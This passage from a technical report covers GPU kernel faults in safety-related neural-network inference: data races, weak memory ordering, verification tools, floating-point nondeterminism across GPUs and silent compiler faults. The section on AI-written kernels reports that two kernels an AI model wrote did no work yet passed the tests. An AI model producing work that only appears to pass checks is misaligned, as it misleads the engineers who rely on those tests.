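On older GPUs, the missing barrier could have no effect. The four threads belong to one warp, and the threads of a warp used to execute in lockstep, so thread 1 had always finished the first step before thread 0 began the second. Nayak, Ghosh and Basu (2026), in *Towards an Accurate GPU Data Race Detector*, compare this to an implicit barrier after every instruction. Some programmers relied on lockstep execution and left out barriers within a warp to save time.

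In 2017, NVIDIA introduced independent thread scheduling with its Volta generation of GPUs. Threads of the same warp no longer have to run in lockstep, which prevents some programs with locks from getting stuck. NVIDIA also added a barrier for single warps, which programmers now have to use where they once relied on lockstep. A kernel that had worked for years could therefore fail on a new chip without being edited, because the chip activated a fault that was already in the code.

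Compilers can hide such faults too. Recent GPUs have units that copy data or multiply matrices in the background while the thread that started the operation continues. The thread must explicitly wait for the result before using it. In an example kernel from CUTLASS, Wu, Vennam and colleagues found that threads signalled that a memory area could be released without waiting for their reads from it to finish. The compiler in CUDA 13.2 adds the missing wait, so the compiled kernel is correct, but later versions are not guaranteed to do so.

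### Writes that become visible out of order

An ordinary barrier synchronizes only the threads within a block. Threads in different blocks communicate through global memory, for example to combine the parts of a long sum. One block writes its partial sum and then sets a flag to show it is ready. Another block waits for the flag and then reads the partial sum.

GPUs can reorder memory accesses to save time, so the second block may read the new flag but the old sum. Hardware that allows this reordering has a weak memory model. Programmers prevent it with a fence, an instruction that keeps the memory accesses before it from changing places with those after it. Both blocks need one, the first between its two writes and the second between its two reads.

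In 2015, Alglave, Batty and colleagues measured how often this happens on eight NVIDIA and AMD GPUs released between 2008 and 2014 (*GPU Concurrency*). They ran a set of litmus tests, programs of a few instructions that each check for one particular reordering, 100,000 times each. All the GPUs except the oldest showed weak behaviour. The table shows how many stale reads occurred on five NVIDIA GPUs in the test with a flag and a data value, when the two threads were in different blocks.

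| Fence | GTX 540M | Tesla C2075 | GTX 660 | GTX Titan | GTX 750 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,979 | 10,581 | 3,635 | 6,011 | 3 |
| For one block | 0 | 308 | 14 | 1,696 | 0 |
| For the whole GPU | 0 | 187 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| For GPU and CPU | 0 | 162 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A fence that covers only one block is too weak for this purpose. This mistake had a visible effect on the GTX Titan but not on the GTX 540M or the GTX 750. On the Tesla C2075, even the strongest fence did not prevent stale reads with the compiler's default settings. The stale reads disappeared only when the researchers also changed how the program used the cache.

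The results also depended on what else the GPU was doing. On the GTX Titan, two types of reordering appeared only when other threads kept the memory busy, and one of them then occurred in up to 6,673 of 100,000 runs. Tests on an otherwise idle GPU can therefore miss faults that appear in a busy system. The cuBLAS error also corrupted results only under concurrent load, though it may have had a different cause.

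Alglave and colleagues found mistakes of this kind in published code. The textbook *CUDA by Example*, which NVIDIA endorsed, contained a lock without fences. A lock is meant to let only one thread at a time change shared data. The book used the lock to calculate a dot product, the sum of products that a fully connected layer computes for each output. Each block added its part to a common total.

In a litmus test based on this lock, a thread on the GTX Titan acquired the lock and still read an outdated value in 512 of 100,000 runs. In the dot product, a block that read an outdated total could add its part to it and erase another block's contribution. The test never failed on the GTX 540M or the GTX 750, so a developer with one of these GPUs might never have noticed the fault. NVIDIA published a correction that added the fences. Other published code with missing fences included a work queue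 that could lose tasks and a lock for databases.

The researchers also wrote a formal memory model for NVIDIA GPUs, a set of exact rules for which results the hardware may produce. It allowed every behaviour they had observed in 10,930 litmus tests. This doesn't prove the model correct, because a further test could still refute it. The chips are now old, so the failure counts don't apply to current GPUs.

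A tool can use a formal model to check every result that the model allows a program to produce. *GPUMC* (2025) describes such a tool, which finds data races, barrier divergence and synchronisation that covers too few threads, and can correct some of these faults automatically. According to Nayak and colleagues, users first have to convert the GPU program into a CPU program by hand. A proof from such a tool holds only if the chip obeys the model.

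### How common these faults are

Wu, Zhou and colleagues collected 319 bugs that developers had fixed in five open-source CUDA projects, including a speech recogniser and two neural-network libraries. Of these, 217 were in kernels, and 27 of the kernel bugs (12.4 per cent) concerned synchronisation. Ten of the 27 only made the program slower. The other 17 caused tests to pass on some runs and fail on others, and they stayed in the code for a median of 144 days.

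The study could count only bugs that someone had noticed and fixed, so it probably underestimates the share of races. *An Investigation on Numerical Bugs in GPU Programs Towards Automated Bug Detection* (2026) later collected 397 bugs, but only numerical ones.

Two studies from 2026 searched current libraries for bugs. *Racer* (Vu and Tan, 2026) checked 2,408 kernels from 41 code repositories and found 82 bugs, only four of them data races. The tool could not analyse 499 of the kernels, in some cases because of how their threads synchronised, so there may be more data races.

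Wu, Vennam and colleagues examined 189 kernel configurations from 12 libraries and compilers, verified 105 and flagged 64 for potential faults. Several of the faults were missing barriers in widely used software, including PyTorch, the language-model server vLLM and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM. In PyTorch, one thread could store a value while another was scaling it.

The figure of 64 needs interpretation because the tool is designed for kernels with especially complicated synchronisation and reports every violation of the rules, even when several threads write the same value to the same cell. Thirteen of the flagged configurations are also variants of FlashAttention kernels that share two underlying problems. Still, the developers of many of these libraries confirmed the faults, and several have corrected them. Races therefore seem to be rare across all kernels but fairly common in the fastest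 and most complicated ones.

### Kernels written by AI models

AI models now write many GPU kernels, and studies disagree on how often these contain races. *AccelSync* (2026) covers kernels for neural-network accelerators other than GPUs. It reports synchronisation hazards in 23 of 120 AI-written kernels (19.2 per cent) but only 3 of 6,292 public production kernels (0.048 per cent). The production kernels had presumably been through review and regular use, which makes the comparison less fair.

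Other AI-written kernels did much better. Vedadi Gargary, Ebner and colleagues (2026), in *RESOLVE*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol write 100 kernels for simple operations and kept only those that passed ordinary tests. One added numbers in an order that could vary, and the others appeared to give the same result on every run. Two of them did no work but had still passed the tests. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (2025) reports a proof that an AI-written convolution kernel was equivalent to a simple reference. The kernel had about 6,400 block-wide barriers and 102,000 warp-level ones, while the reference had none.

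*KernelArmor* (Chatterjee, Ibn Zaid and colleagues, 2026), a study led by NVIDIA researchers, looked for several types of fault in 740 programs, most of them AI-written, and reported potential bugs in 582. More than four fifths of the potential bugs were numbers too large for their data type or memory accesses at unsuitable addresses. Races made up only part of the remainder.

One of the races, in an AI-written kernel for training, depended on the input. Each block copied an entry from a table and then set the entry to zero. If the input listed the same position twice, two blocks worked on the same entry, and the slower one could copy a zero. A test with distinct positions would never reveal the fault.

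### Proving that no two threads can race

The simplest way to avoid races is to use barriers generously, which usually slows the program only slightly. When Wu, Vennam and colleagues used their verifier to remove unnecessary synchronisation from 83 kernels, the median speedup was 1 per cent and the largest was 15 per cent. For a safety function, giving up that 1 per cent will often make sense, but adding barriers doesn't show that every necessary one is in place.

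A proof can show that a kernel has no races. Every race involves two threads, however many threads the kernel has. *GPUVerify*, by Betts, Chong and colleagues, describes a tool of the same name that uses this fact. The tool reduces the kernel to a sequential program for any two different threads. If these two can't race, no two threads can, so one proof covers all 523,776 possible pairs in a block of 1,024 threads.

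The translation, which Donaldson explains in *The GPUVerify Method*, has three main steps:

1. Both threads follow the same path through the code. A thread that would skip a branch goes through it with its instructions switched off. If one thread is on and the other off at a barrier, the tool reports barrier divergence.
2. For each thread, the tool records which memory cells it has read and written since the last barrier.
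3. A theorem prover checks whether one thread can ever write to a cell that the other has read or written in the same interval.

In the first step of the four-number example, each thread i below 2 reads cells i and i + 2 and writes cell i. Two threads i and j could conflict only if i = j or if i and j differed by 2. Neither is possible, because the threads are different and both numbers are 0 or 1, so there is no race. In the second step only thread 0 does anything. If the barrier is missing, both steps belong to the same interval, and the prover finds a counterexample with i = 0 and j = 1, because thread 0 reads cell 1 in the second step and thread 1 writes to it in the first.

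The tool doesn't have to try all the orders in which the threads could run. If an interval contains no race, every order gives the same result, so one order is enough. (Operations that the hardware performs in one indivisible step, such as atomic additions, need separate treatment.)

The reduction ignores what the other threads have written, so the tool conservatively assumes that shared memory can contain anything after a barrier. This causes false alarms when a kernel reads an address from shared memory, because under this assumption two threads might receive the same address. The user has to supply extra facts about the memory contents to rule out that possibility.

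False alarms also arise because the tool analyses the kernel without the CPU program that starts it. For example, a kernel in the speech recogniser Kaldi copies one half of a matrix onto the other. It would have a race if the matrix were not square, but the CPU program checks that it is square before starting the kernel. Nayak and colleagues tested several tools on 22 programs, and 35 of GPUVerify's 44 reports were false alarms. Their own tool, HGRD, which also analyses the CPU code, found all 15 real races and raised no false alarms, though they had selected the programs themselves.

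Code that works can also fail a proof check. *LARK* (2026) reports on ten production kernels, which the researchers rewrote slightly before checking. Nine passed, but in the tenth, one thread read a cell while another was writing to it, then discarded the value it had read. No test of the output can detect this race. In a safety-related system, removing the race would probably be easier than arguing that every future compiler will leave it harmless.

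A kernel without races can still add up the wrong cells. SentryWard also compares the kernel's formula with that of a reference, but only for fixed matrix sizes and for kernels whose sequence of steps doesn't depend on the data. It treats numbers as exact, so it ignores rounding differences from adding in a different order. It also assumes that every write is visible immediately, so it doesn't cover weak memory behaviour.

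### Finding races by running the program

Dynamic race checkers record a program's memory accesses and synchronisation while it runs, and report two accesses to the same memory cell if nothing fixes their order. They raise few false alarms, but they can miss any race that doesn't show up in the runs they observe. According to Nayak and colleagues, the checker iGUARD missed 9 of the 15 races in their test programs. It made programs up to 60 times slower and needed at least four times as much memory, so it is suited to development rather than to systems in operation.

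NVIDIA's checker, Compute Sanitizer, looks for races in shared memory but not in global memory. It reported none of the four races that Vu and Tan found. Chatterjee and colleagues compared several tools on 23 programs with planted races. iGUARD found 1 race, Compute Sanitizer found 9, and SuperCollider, which delays memory accesses to provoke races, found 20. SuperCollider's developers had written the test programs, so the comparison may have favoured it. KernelArmor, which analyses the code without running it, found all 14 races that were each confined to a single kernel, but could not find the other 9, which involved several kernels, several GPUs or the CPU.

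Vedadi Gargary and colleagues also use delays, but insert them into the compiled machine code. Their tool runs a kernel several times on the same input, with and without delays, and compares the contents of memory bit by bit. To test it, they had an AI model plant synchronisation faults in kernels, which gave 143 usable cases. The tool detected 92. Of the 51 it missed, 3 were in code that never ran, 28 never changed the final result, and 20 were between threads of the same warp, which the delays can't separate. Faults that depended on lockstep would be in this last group.

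Ninety of the 92 detected faults appeared without added delays, so repeating a test and comparing the results exactly is a useful check that takes few resources. But real faults can be harder to provoke. In three large kernels that each run an entire model, the tool found four previously unknown problems, two of which appeared only with delays.

The stronger methods are difficult to use on a complete network mainly because NVIDIA supplies cuBLAS and its neural-network library cuDNN only in compiled form. GPUVerify and HGRD need the source code, and SentryWard needs the intermediate code. KernelArmor checks whether a program calls such a library correctly, but assumes that the library is correct. Developers can still test the compiled library with repeated runs and added delays. A clean result is evidence only for the matrix sizes, inputs and chip they tested, so they have to repeat the tests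 whenever the library or the GPU changes.

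## Results that change with the order of arithmetic

A kernel without data races can still return different numbers for the same input, because the result of a long sum on a computer depends on the order of the additions. Neural networks mostly use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that sets their size. The 16-bit format binary16 has 11 significant binary digits, so it can represent every whole number up to 2,048 exactly, but only the even ones between 2,048 and 4,096.

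Suppose a program adds 2,048 + 1 + 1 from left to right in a number format that can represent 2,048 and 2,050 but not 2,049. The exact result of the first addition, 2,049, is halfway between those two values, and the usual rounding rule rounds this tie to 2,048. The same happens in the second addition, so the total is 2,048. Adding the two ones first gives 2,048 + 2 = 2,050, which is the exact answer.

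Both programs comply with IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic. The standard doesn't prescribe an order for long sums, as Fasi et al. (2021) explain in *Numerical behavior of NVIDIA tensor cores*. A fully connected layer with 4,096 inputs adds up 4,096 products for each output, and for several reasons, GPU software may group them differently from one calculation to the next.

### How a GPU changes the order

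An atomic addition lets many blocks add to the same memory cell without losing any contribution. The blocks add their parts in whatever order they finish, so two runs can round differently. Most inference kernels no longer need atomic additions, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a study by the AI company Thinking Machines. They combine partial sums in a fixed order instead, which takes little extra time. When the company repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, all the results were identical bit for bit.

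The bits of a result can change with the batch size, the number of inputs the network processes together, because the library may choose a different kernel for a different batch size. In another test by Thinking Machines, the first row of a matrix product depended on whether the GPU calculated it alone or with 2,047 others. A server's batch size depends on how many people are using it. A driving system that classifies all the objects in an image as one batch could have the same problem, since the number of objects changes from frame to frame.

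Changing the tile size doesn't always change the order of addition. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes matrix kernels that work in sequence through K, the dimension being summed. In these kernels, the order depends on how many products each instruction combines, and the tile size affects only the speed.

Software can also choose between different algorithms for the same layer. In *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023) ran image classifiers in TensorFlow on 75 combinations of processor and memory, 11 of them with GPUs. Before the first image, TensorFlow timed each available convolution algorithm once and kept the fastest. Some of these algorithms use fewer multiplications but round at additional points. Small disturbances on the computer could change which one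 was fastest in this test. A P100 GPU produced four different results in 33 runs with the same image. Across all the GPUs, 39 of 99 outputs varied between runs. The study used a TensorFlow version from 2021, so current software may vary less.

The fastest kernel settings also depend on the chip. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran the same search for the fastest kernel on three types of NVIDIA GPU. The search selected the same settings on all three for only three of nine matrix shapes. When they repeated the search on one GPU, the selected settings changed for one of the nine shapes.

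### What matrix units and short formats add

An ordinary multiply-and-add instruction adds one product to a running total and rounds once, and IEEE 754 determines every bit of the result. A tensor core, the matrix unit in NVIDIA's recent GPUs, adds several products to the total at once, and NVIDIA's documentation describes the order and rounding as "unspecified".

Fasi et al. worked out the behaviour of three GPU types by feeding them numbers for which different designs would give different answers. They found that the arithmetic unit lines up all the numbers with the largest one and cuts off any digits that extend too far to the right. As a result, a smaller input can produce a larger sum. On the V100, 1 plus four products of 2⁻²⁴ gave exactly 1, because all four products were cut off. When the researchers replaced the 1 with 1 − 2⁻²⁴, the result was 1 + 2⁻²³.

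*An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025) found that tensor cores don't exactly follow rounding towards zero, one of the standard IEEE 754 modes, although earlier work had concluded that they do. On two generations of tensor core, 2 − 2⁻⁴⁰ gives 2, whereas rounding towards zero would give a number below 2.

In *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, Khattak and Mikaitis (2025) built software models of eleven GPUs and corrected them until they matched the hardware bit for bit on sets of up to ten million random inputs. The table shows how many products each unit adds before it rounds, and how many binary digits after the point it keeps while adding.

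| GPU | Products, 16-bit inputs | Digits kept | Products, 8-bit inputs | Digits kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 4 | 23 | – | – |
| A100 | 8 | 24 | – | – |
| L40S | 8 | 24 | 16 | 13 |
| H100 | 16 | 25 | 32 | 13 |
| B200 | 16 | 25 | 32 | 25 |

The same kernel can therefore return different bits on an A100 and an H100, even if the software adds the numbers in the same order. On the H100, the result for 8-bit inputs also depends on the instruction, because one type of instruction first converts them to 16 bits. None of the eleven GPUs is an automotive chip, so a car maker would have to repeat such tests on its own hardware. Other manufacturers' units also differ, and *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) extends the method to three generations of AMD chips.

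Shorter formats make each rounding coarser. The 16-bit format bfloat16, which is common in language models, has only 8 significant binary digits, so the gaps between neighbouring values are eight times as large as in binary16. Arithmetic specified as 32-bit may also run at lower precision. According to Cooper and colleagues, NVIDIA GPUs typically run 32-bit matrix multiplications on tensor cores in the TF32 format, which shortens the inputs, unless developers switch this off. PyTorch's switch has no effect on kernels generated by Triton, a widely used GPU compiler, so developers have to set the option there separately, and forgetting to do so is a configuration fault.

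### Telling rounding from a fault

Run-to-run variation means the same software on the same chip returns different bits for the same input and batch size. A platform difference is a difference between types of chip, each of which returns the same bits every time. Either can be acceptable if the results stay within the rounding error that the specification allows. A result outside that range is evidence of a fault, and so is any difference if the specification requires identical bits.

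To distinguish rounding differences from faults, an engineer can first repeat the calculation on one chip with everything else fixed. If the bits change, the likely causes are atomic additions, a new choice of algorithm or a data race. If they stay the same but differ from those of another chip, the engineer can compare both results with a slow reference calculation in 64-bit arithmetic. If both are close to the reference, they probably differ only by rounding, while a large error in one of them points to a fault. Repetition alone isn't enough, because the size-dependent cuBLAS fault could return the same wrong matrix every time.

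The inputs also have to be identical, which is easy to get wrong. *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (2020) compared an image classifier on several phones, and two of them gave different predictions from the rest. The researchers suspected that the phones decoded JPEG files differently, and the disagreement disappeared with PNG files. Cooper and colleagues found that one language model's standard prompt contained the current date. In tests that ran past midnight, the change of date alone caused as many as 38 per cent of the answers to appear to depend on the GPU.

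### How often outputs and decisions change

The effect is clearest in language models, which write one token, or word fragment, at a time, with each token depending on all those before it. Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with random sampling switched off, and received 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and further differences followed.

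Cooper and colleagues tested three smaller models on four sets of questions, using three types of GPU. Depending on the model and the set, the text differed between at least two of the GPU types for 31 to 100 per cent of the questions. On a single GPU, up to 25 per cent of the comparisons showed a difference because the software had grouped the questions into different batches.

They traced this to near-ties. At about 1 per cent of positions, the most probable token was no more than about 10 per cent more likely than the runner-up. Moving to another GPU typically changed the ratio between the two probabilities by about 6 per cent, enough to reverse some of these choices. If each token has a 0.3 per cent chance of changing, a 300-token answer has a 59 per cent chance of changing somewhere.

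A perception network usually processes an image in one pass and doesn't feed its decisions back into itself, so these rates don't apply to it. Schlögl and colleagues found up to 26 different outputs for the same image and model across their 75 platforms, but the label rarely changed. In one case where it did, two Intel processors labelled an image "Shirt" with a confidence of 0.50000011, while an AMD processor labelled it "Coat" with 0.49999996.

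Newer measurements show similar results. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026), in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, ran a small image classifier with two sets of kernels on the same Arm processor. The outputs differed for all 1,000 test images, but no labels changed. *Towards Practical Precision Agriculture* (2026) reports that switching a fruit detector on an NVIDIA GPU from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic changed the average detection score, on a scale from 0 to 1, by between −0.0011 and +0.0004. This is weaker evidence than unchanged labels, because an average can stay about the same while some detections appear and others disappear.

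Images near a decision boundary are easy to construct. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment*, made small changes to medical images until a model was right on one GPU and wrong when spread over several. They succeeded with 21 to 43 per cent of the images for two simpler models and 32 to 98 per cent for models that combine images and text. The label would change far less often for ordinary images, because these rates come from a deliberate search. Möller, Pirch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends*, showed that an attacker can also exploit the small differences between mathematics libraries.

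None of these studies measured how often rounding differences make a detector on a vehicle's GPU report or miss a pedestrian in ordinary traffic. Detectors normally report an object only if its confidence score exceeds a threshold, so rounding could move a borderline score above or below it.

### Testing without an exact answer

Because several results are acceptable, testers usually compare a kernel's output with a reference and allow a tolerance. However, a tolerance wide enough for rounding can also hide a real fault. Suppose a layer adds 4,096 equal products, and storing the total in bfloat16 can change it by up to 0.4 per cent. A kernel whose loop stops one step too early leaves out one product, which changes the total by only 0.02 per cent, so it will pass any test whose tolerance allows for the rounding.

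Thinking Machines recommends finding the cause of each difference instead of widening the tolerance whenever a test fails. This seems right for safety-related kernels, since a failing test may be the only sign of a fault that does far more damage at another matrix size.

For ordinary matrix multiplication, testers can avoid the problem by using small whole numbers as inputs. If every product and partial sum fits exactly into the format, no rounding occurs and every order of addition gives the same bits. With inputs between −3 and 3, a sum of 4,096 products never exceeds 36,864, which a 32-bit result holds exactly. Testers can then check for the exact answer, which exposes a missing product unless that product is zero. This method doesn't work for convolution algorithms that first transform their inputs into fractions, and it can't detect rounding errors that occur with real data.

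Tolerances for whole networks are usually set on average accuracy, an even looser standard. According to *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019), the first version of MLPerf, an industry benchmark for inference speed, accepted a standard image classifier if it kept 99 per cent of its 32-bit accuracy of 76.456 per cent. On 50,000 test images, that allows about 380 more mistakes. This may be reasonable for comparing speed, but a safety engineer would need to know which images were affected.

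Test results from the training computer may also not hold on the vehicle's chip. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra note that, according to NVIDIA's cuDNN documentation, no routine is guaranteed to give bit-identical results across GPU generations. Testing on the right chip can also go wrong. In one of their comparisons, the inference software accepted a request for a particular set of kernels but ran a different set without reporting an error. They noticed only because they had recorded which kernels ran, and they had to discard the comparison.

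### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to keep everything that influences the order of arithmetic constant. Developers can search for the fastest algorithm once, save the result, and keep using the same batch size, library version and type of chip. *EigenAI* (2026) recommends using only one GPU generation for this reason, and warns that the deterministic settings in PyTorch and TensorFlow cover only some operations. A car maker can control these conditions more easily than a cloud provider can, but has to retest after every change.

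When the batch size has to vary, engineers can use batch-invariant kernels, which add the numbers for each input in the same order however many other inputs are in the batch. With such kernels, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines' answers about Feynman were identical, but its matrix multiplications ran about 20 per cent slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, even after some optimisation. Most of the added time came from a part that nobody had yet tuned thoroughly. Results can still differ between types of GPU.

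To get identical bits on different GPUs, Cooper and colleagues wrote matrix kernels that avoid tensor cores, use only ordinary 32-bit instructions and add everything in an order that depends only on the matrix dimensions. Three generations of GPU gave identical bits in seven test cases. In tests of whole models, the text still differed for only one question in one of twelve test combinations, because other kernels did not do their arithmetic in a fixed order. Avoiding tensor cores means giving up their speed, which on an A100 is up to 16 times that of 32-bit arithmetic, according to Mary (2021) in *Multiple Word Arithmetic with GPU Tensor Cores*.

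Higher precision without a fixed order of arithmetic makes changes rarer but doesn't eliminate them. With 32-bit calculations and NVIDIA's usual kernels, the answers to up to 0.5 per cent of the questions still differed between GPUs. Cooper and colleagues estimate that making the rounding differences ten times smaller makes changed tokens ten times rarer, so only identical results would rule them out completely.

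Integer arithmetic avoids the problem because integer additions are exact in any order, as long as the total fits in the available bits. Quantisation converts a network's weights and intermediate values to short integers, often of 8 bits. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra ran two quantised image networks on two Arm processors that use different instructions, and each network gave identical outputs on both processors for all 500 test images. They explain that some Intel-compatible processors are an exception, because one of their instructions limits intermediate sums to 16 bits and cuts off anything larger.

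These results are from CPUs. The principle should also hold for GPUs that add 8-bit products in 32-bit integers, but the steps that convert and rescale the values can still round differently. *Why can 2 times 3 sometimes equal 7* (2021), an engineer's account of Android's neural-network interface, describes integer calculations that differ between devices. Quantisation also changes the network, so developers have to measure its accuracy again.

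Another approach is to calculate how large the rounding error can become. Mary gives the standard bound for a matrix product:

|Ĉ − C| ≤ n u |A||B|

Here Ĉ is the computed result, C is the exact one, n is the number of products in each sum, and u is the largest relative error of one rounding. |A||B| is the product of A and B after all minus signs are removed from their entries. For 4,096 products with binary16 totals, u is 1/2,048 and n u is 2, so the bound is useless because it permits an error twice the sum of the products' magnitudes. With 32-bit totals, n u falls to about 0.00024, and the bound can be useful for a single layer.

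A bound for a complete network is much harder to obtain, because each layer can enlarge the errors of the one before. Researchers can prove for some networks that small changes to an image won't change the decision. But Murray (2026) points out in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that these proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds. The proofs therefore don't automatically apply to the deployed network.

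Testers can also get an exact expected answer by imitating the hardware. *Hawkeye* (2026) describes how to reproduce tensor-core results on a CPU. This is slow, and testers must know the kernel's order of addition, but it would let them check selected layers on the target chip with no tolerance.

### Whether safety needs identical bits

The main reason to want bit-exact results is that they help engineers find faults. If a system always returns the same bits, any deviation needs an explanation, and engineers can replay an accident exactly. *On the Safe Deployment of Matrix Multiplication in Massively Parallel Safety-Related Systems* uses checksums over the steps of a multiplication to detect hardware errors at run time, and these work only if the steps have a fixed order. It therefore keeps a separate checksum for each thread, because each thread always works through its own part in the same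 order. A fixed order also makes redundant outputs easier to compare.

However, bit-identical results can still be wrong, and they don't protect against changes in the input. A slightly darker camera image will usually change the numbers far more than rounding does, so a perception system that can't tolerate rounding differences probably can't tolerate ordinary sensor noise either. This is the best argument that a bounded error is enough for safety, and the rarity of changed labels supports it.

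The argument depends on a bound, which average accuracy does not provide. Even with a proven bound, some inputs fall so close to a threshold that the decision could go either way, so the rest of the system has to be safe with both outcomes. For example, a car could slow down for a possible pedestrian whether the confidence is 0.49 or 0.51.

For most safety functions, bit-exact results across different chips are therefore probably not worth the loss of speed. It is more reasonable to require repeatable results on the chip and software version used in the vehicle, because this sacrifices much less speed and makes faults easier to find. Across platforms, developers can accept a bounded error if they justify the tolerance for each layer and examine every decision that changes on the target chip.

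## Faults introduced by compilers and closed libraries

A network in a vehicle rarely runs on the same code its developers tested during training. A graph compiler translates the trained model into optimised code for the chip, and closed libraries such as NVIDIA's cuDNN, whose source code users can't read, supply many of the kernels. Faults in the compiler or the libraries can change a network's output far more than rounding does, often without an error message.

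### What each compilation step can get wrong

A graph compiler first imports the model file, usually in the ONNX format, and converts it into its own internal form. Every operator (one step of the calculation, such as a convolution) must keep the same meaning it had in the exporting software, but the definitions keep changing. By 2023, ONNX had gone through 18 versions of its operator set, with 149 additions and 217 updates, according to *Analysis of Failures and Risks in Deep Learning Model Converters* (2023). *Effective Random Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (2023) describes a fault in the open-source compiler TVM that arose because two versions define the Squeeze operator differently.

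The model file may also be invalid. According to ONNX's security documentation, loading a model does not automatically run the format's validity checker. PyTorch could export the Clip operator, which limits values to a range, with an integer type that version 11 of ONNX doesn't allow. Most compilers reject such a file, but NVIDIA's TensorRT could compile it and produce wrong outputs, as Liu, Tan and colleagues (2022) report in *NNSmith*.

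After import, the compiler simplifies the network and fuses operators. Fusion merges several operators into one kernel, so that intermediate results don't have to pass through global memory. Each rewriting rule must give the same result in every case, including unusual ones. Liu and colleagues found that TVM wrongly simplified

⌊(x mod y) / i⌋ × i mod z

to (x mod y) mod z. For x = 7, y = 10, i = 4 and z = 10, the original gives 4 and the simplified version gives 7. Compilers often use such formulas to calculate positions in memory, where a mistake of this kind would make a kernel read the wrong cell.

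The compiler can also change the layout, the order in which an array's values lie in memory. TVM can store the channels of an image in groups of four, which suits processors that handle several values at once, but all later operators must then follow the new order. Liu and colleagues found seven layout faults in TVM. One crashed the compiler when a network added a constant array of size 1 × 1 × 48 to the output of a convolution. A constant of size 1 × 1 × 1 did not cause the crash, so a test that used only that size would have missed the fault.

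Memory reuse is another source of mistakes. If two names in a program refer to the same array, a change made through one must also appear under the other. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 116 faults that made PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile, give wrong results without a warning. The largest group, 21.6 per cent, involved operations that overwrite their input, usually because the compiler had not kept track of which names shared memory.

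Compilers may also change the model's numerical precision. Some deployment tools convert matrix multiplications to short-integer arithmetic on the fly to run them on an accelerator, according to *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023). Higher precision can also cause problems if the compiler applies it to only one of two operations whose results must agree.

When several kernels are available for a layer, as is the case for many layers, TensorRT times the candidates on the target chip and keeps the fastest, much as TensorFlow did in the experiments by Schlögl and colleagues. Small disturbances can change which kernel is chosen, so a second build of the same model may contain a faulty kernel that the first did not. Developers can avoid this by building once, then testing and installing that exact file.

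Where no ready-made kernel exists, the compiler generates the code itself, which can fail in special cases. For example, TVM's CUDA code generator crashed when a network searched for the smallest value in a one-element array, according to *Pattern-Guided Graph Synthesis for Suppressing Known Defects in DL Compiler Fuzzing* (2026).

### How many of these faults are silent

The dangerous compiler faults are those that produce a program that runs but gives wrong results. A compiler crash delays development but rarely endangers anyone, because it leaves no program to install.

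*A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Compiler Bugs* (Shen et al., 2021) analysed faults that developers had reported in three compilers, TVM, Glow and nGraph. According to the survey *Deep Learning Library Testing* (2024), crashes and wrong code were the most common symptoms, and the stage that transforms the compiler's internal form of the network contained the most faults.

Other researchers look for new faults by fuzzing, running a program on many randomly generated inputs. For a graph compiler, each input is a whole network, and most randomly assembled networks are invalid because their operators don't fit together. NNSmith, the fuzzer by Liu and colleagues, has a short specification for each operator of the array sizes and data types that the operator accepts and produces. It builds a network one operator at a time and uses a constraint solver to find sizes that fit. For example,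 an operator that rearranges data into a 62 × 62 × 2 array can only follow one that outputs 7,688 values.

A valid network can still produce infinities or undefined values, such as the square root of a negative number, which makes comparing outputs meaningless. With PyTorch's default weights, this happened in 56.8 per cent of the 20-operator networks generated by the fuzzer NNSmith. NNSmith therefore adjusts the weights and inputs in small steps, much as in training, until no operator produces such values. This works for 98 per cent of the networks. NNSmith then compares the compiled network's output with PyTorch's uncompiled result, using a wide tolerance for rounding. If they disagree, it compiles the network again without optimisation to check whether an optimisation caused the difference.

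In seven months NNSmith found 72 faults: 40 in TVM, 12 in Microsoft's ONNX Runtime, 10 in TensorRT and 10 in PyTorch's ONNX exporter. Developers confirmed 58 of them. In the transformation stage, 86 per cent of the faults appeared only when several operators occurred together. Tests of single layers would have missed these, so developers also have to test the compiled network as a whole.

*Pattern-Guided Graph Synthesis for Suppressing Known Defects in DL Compiler Fuzzing* also separated wrong results from crashes in its 2026 fuzzing campaign. Li and colleagues counted the symptoms in torch.compile reports that PyTorch's developers had marked high priority.

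| Study | Faults or reports | Silently wrong results | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 575 | 151 | 26% |
| Liu and colleagues | 72 | 17 | 24% |
| *Pattern-Guided Graph Synthesis for Suppressing Known Defects in DL Compiler Fuzzing* | 25 | 10 | 40% |
| Li and colleagues | 138 | 57 | 41% |

The shares are not directly comparable. High-priority reports over-represent serious faults, while fuzzers find crashes more easily than silent faults, because a crash is obvious without a reference result. Li and colleagues tested five existing fuzzers on known silent faults in torch.compile. Together, the fuzzers detected only 33.8 per cent of them, and none of those in the step that captures the network from the Python program. The proportion of silent faults among those that remain after fuzzing is therefore probably higher than the table shows.

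GPU-specific code seems especially prone to faults. In the 2026 campaign, 6 of the 8 faults in TVM were in GPU scheduling or CUDA code generation, and 4 of the 6 in ONNX Runtime were in optimisations for CUDA.

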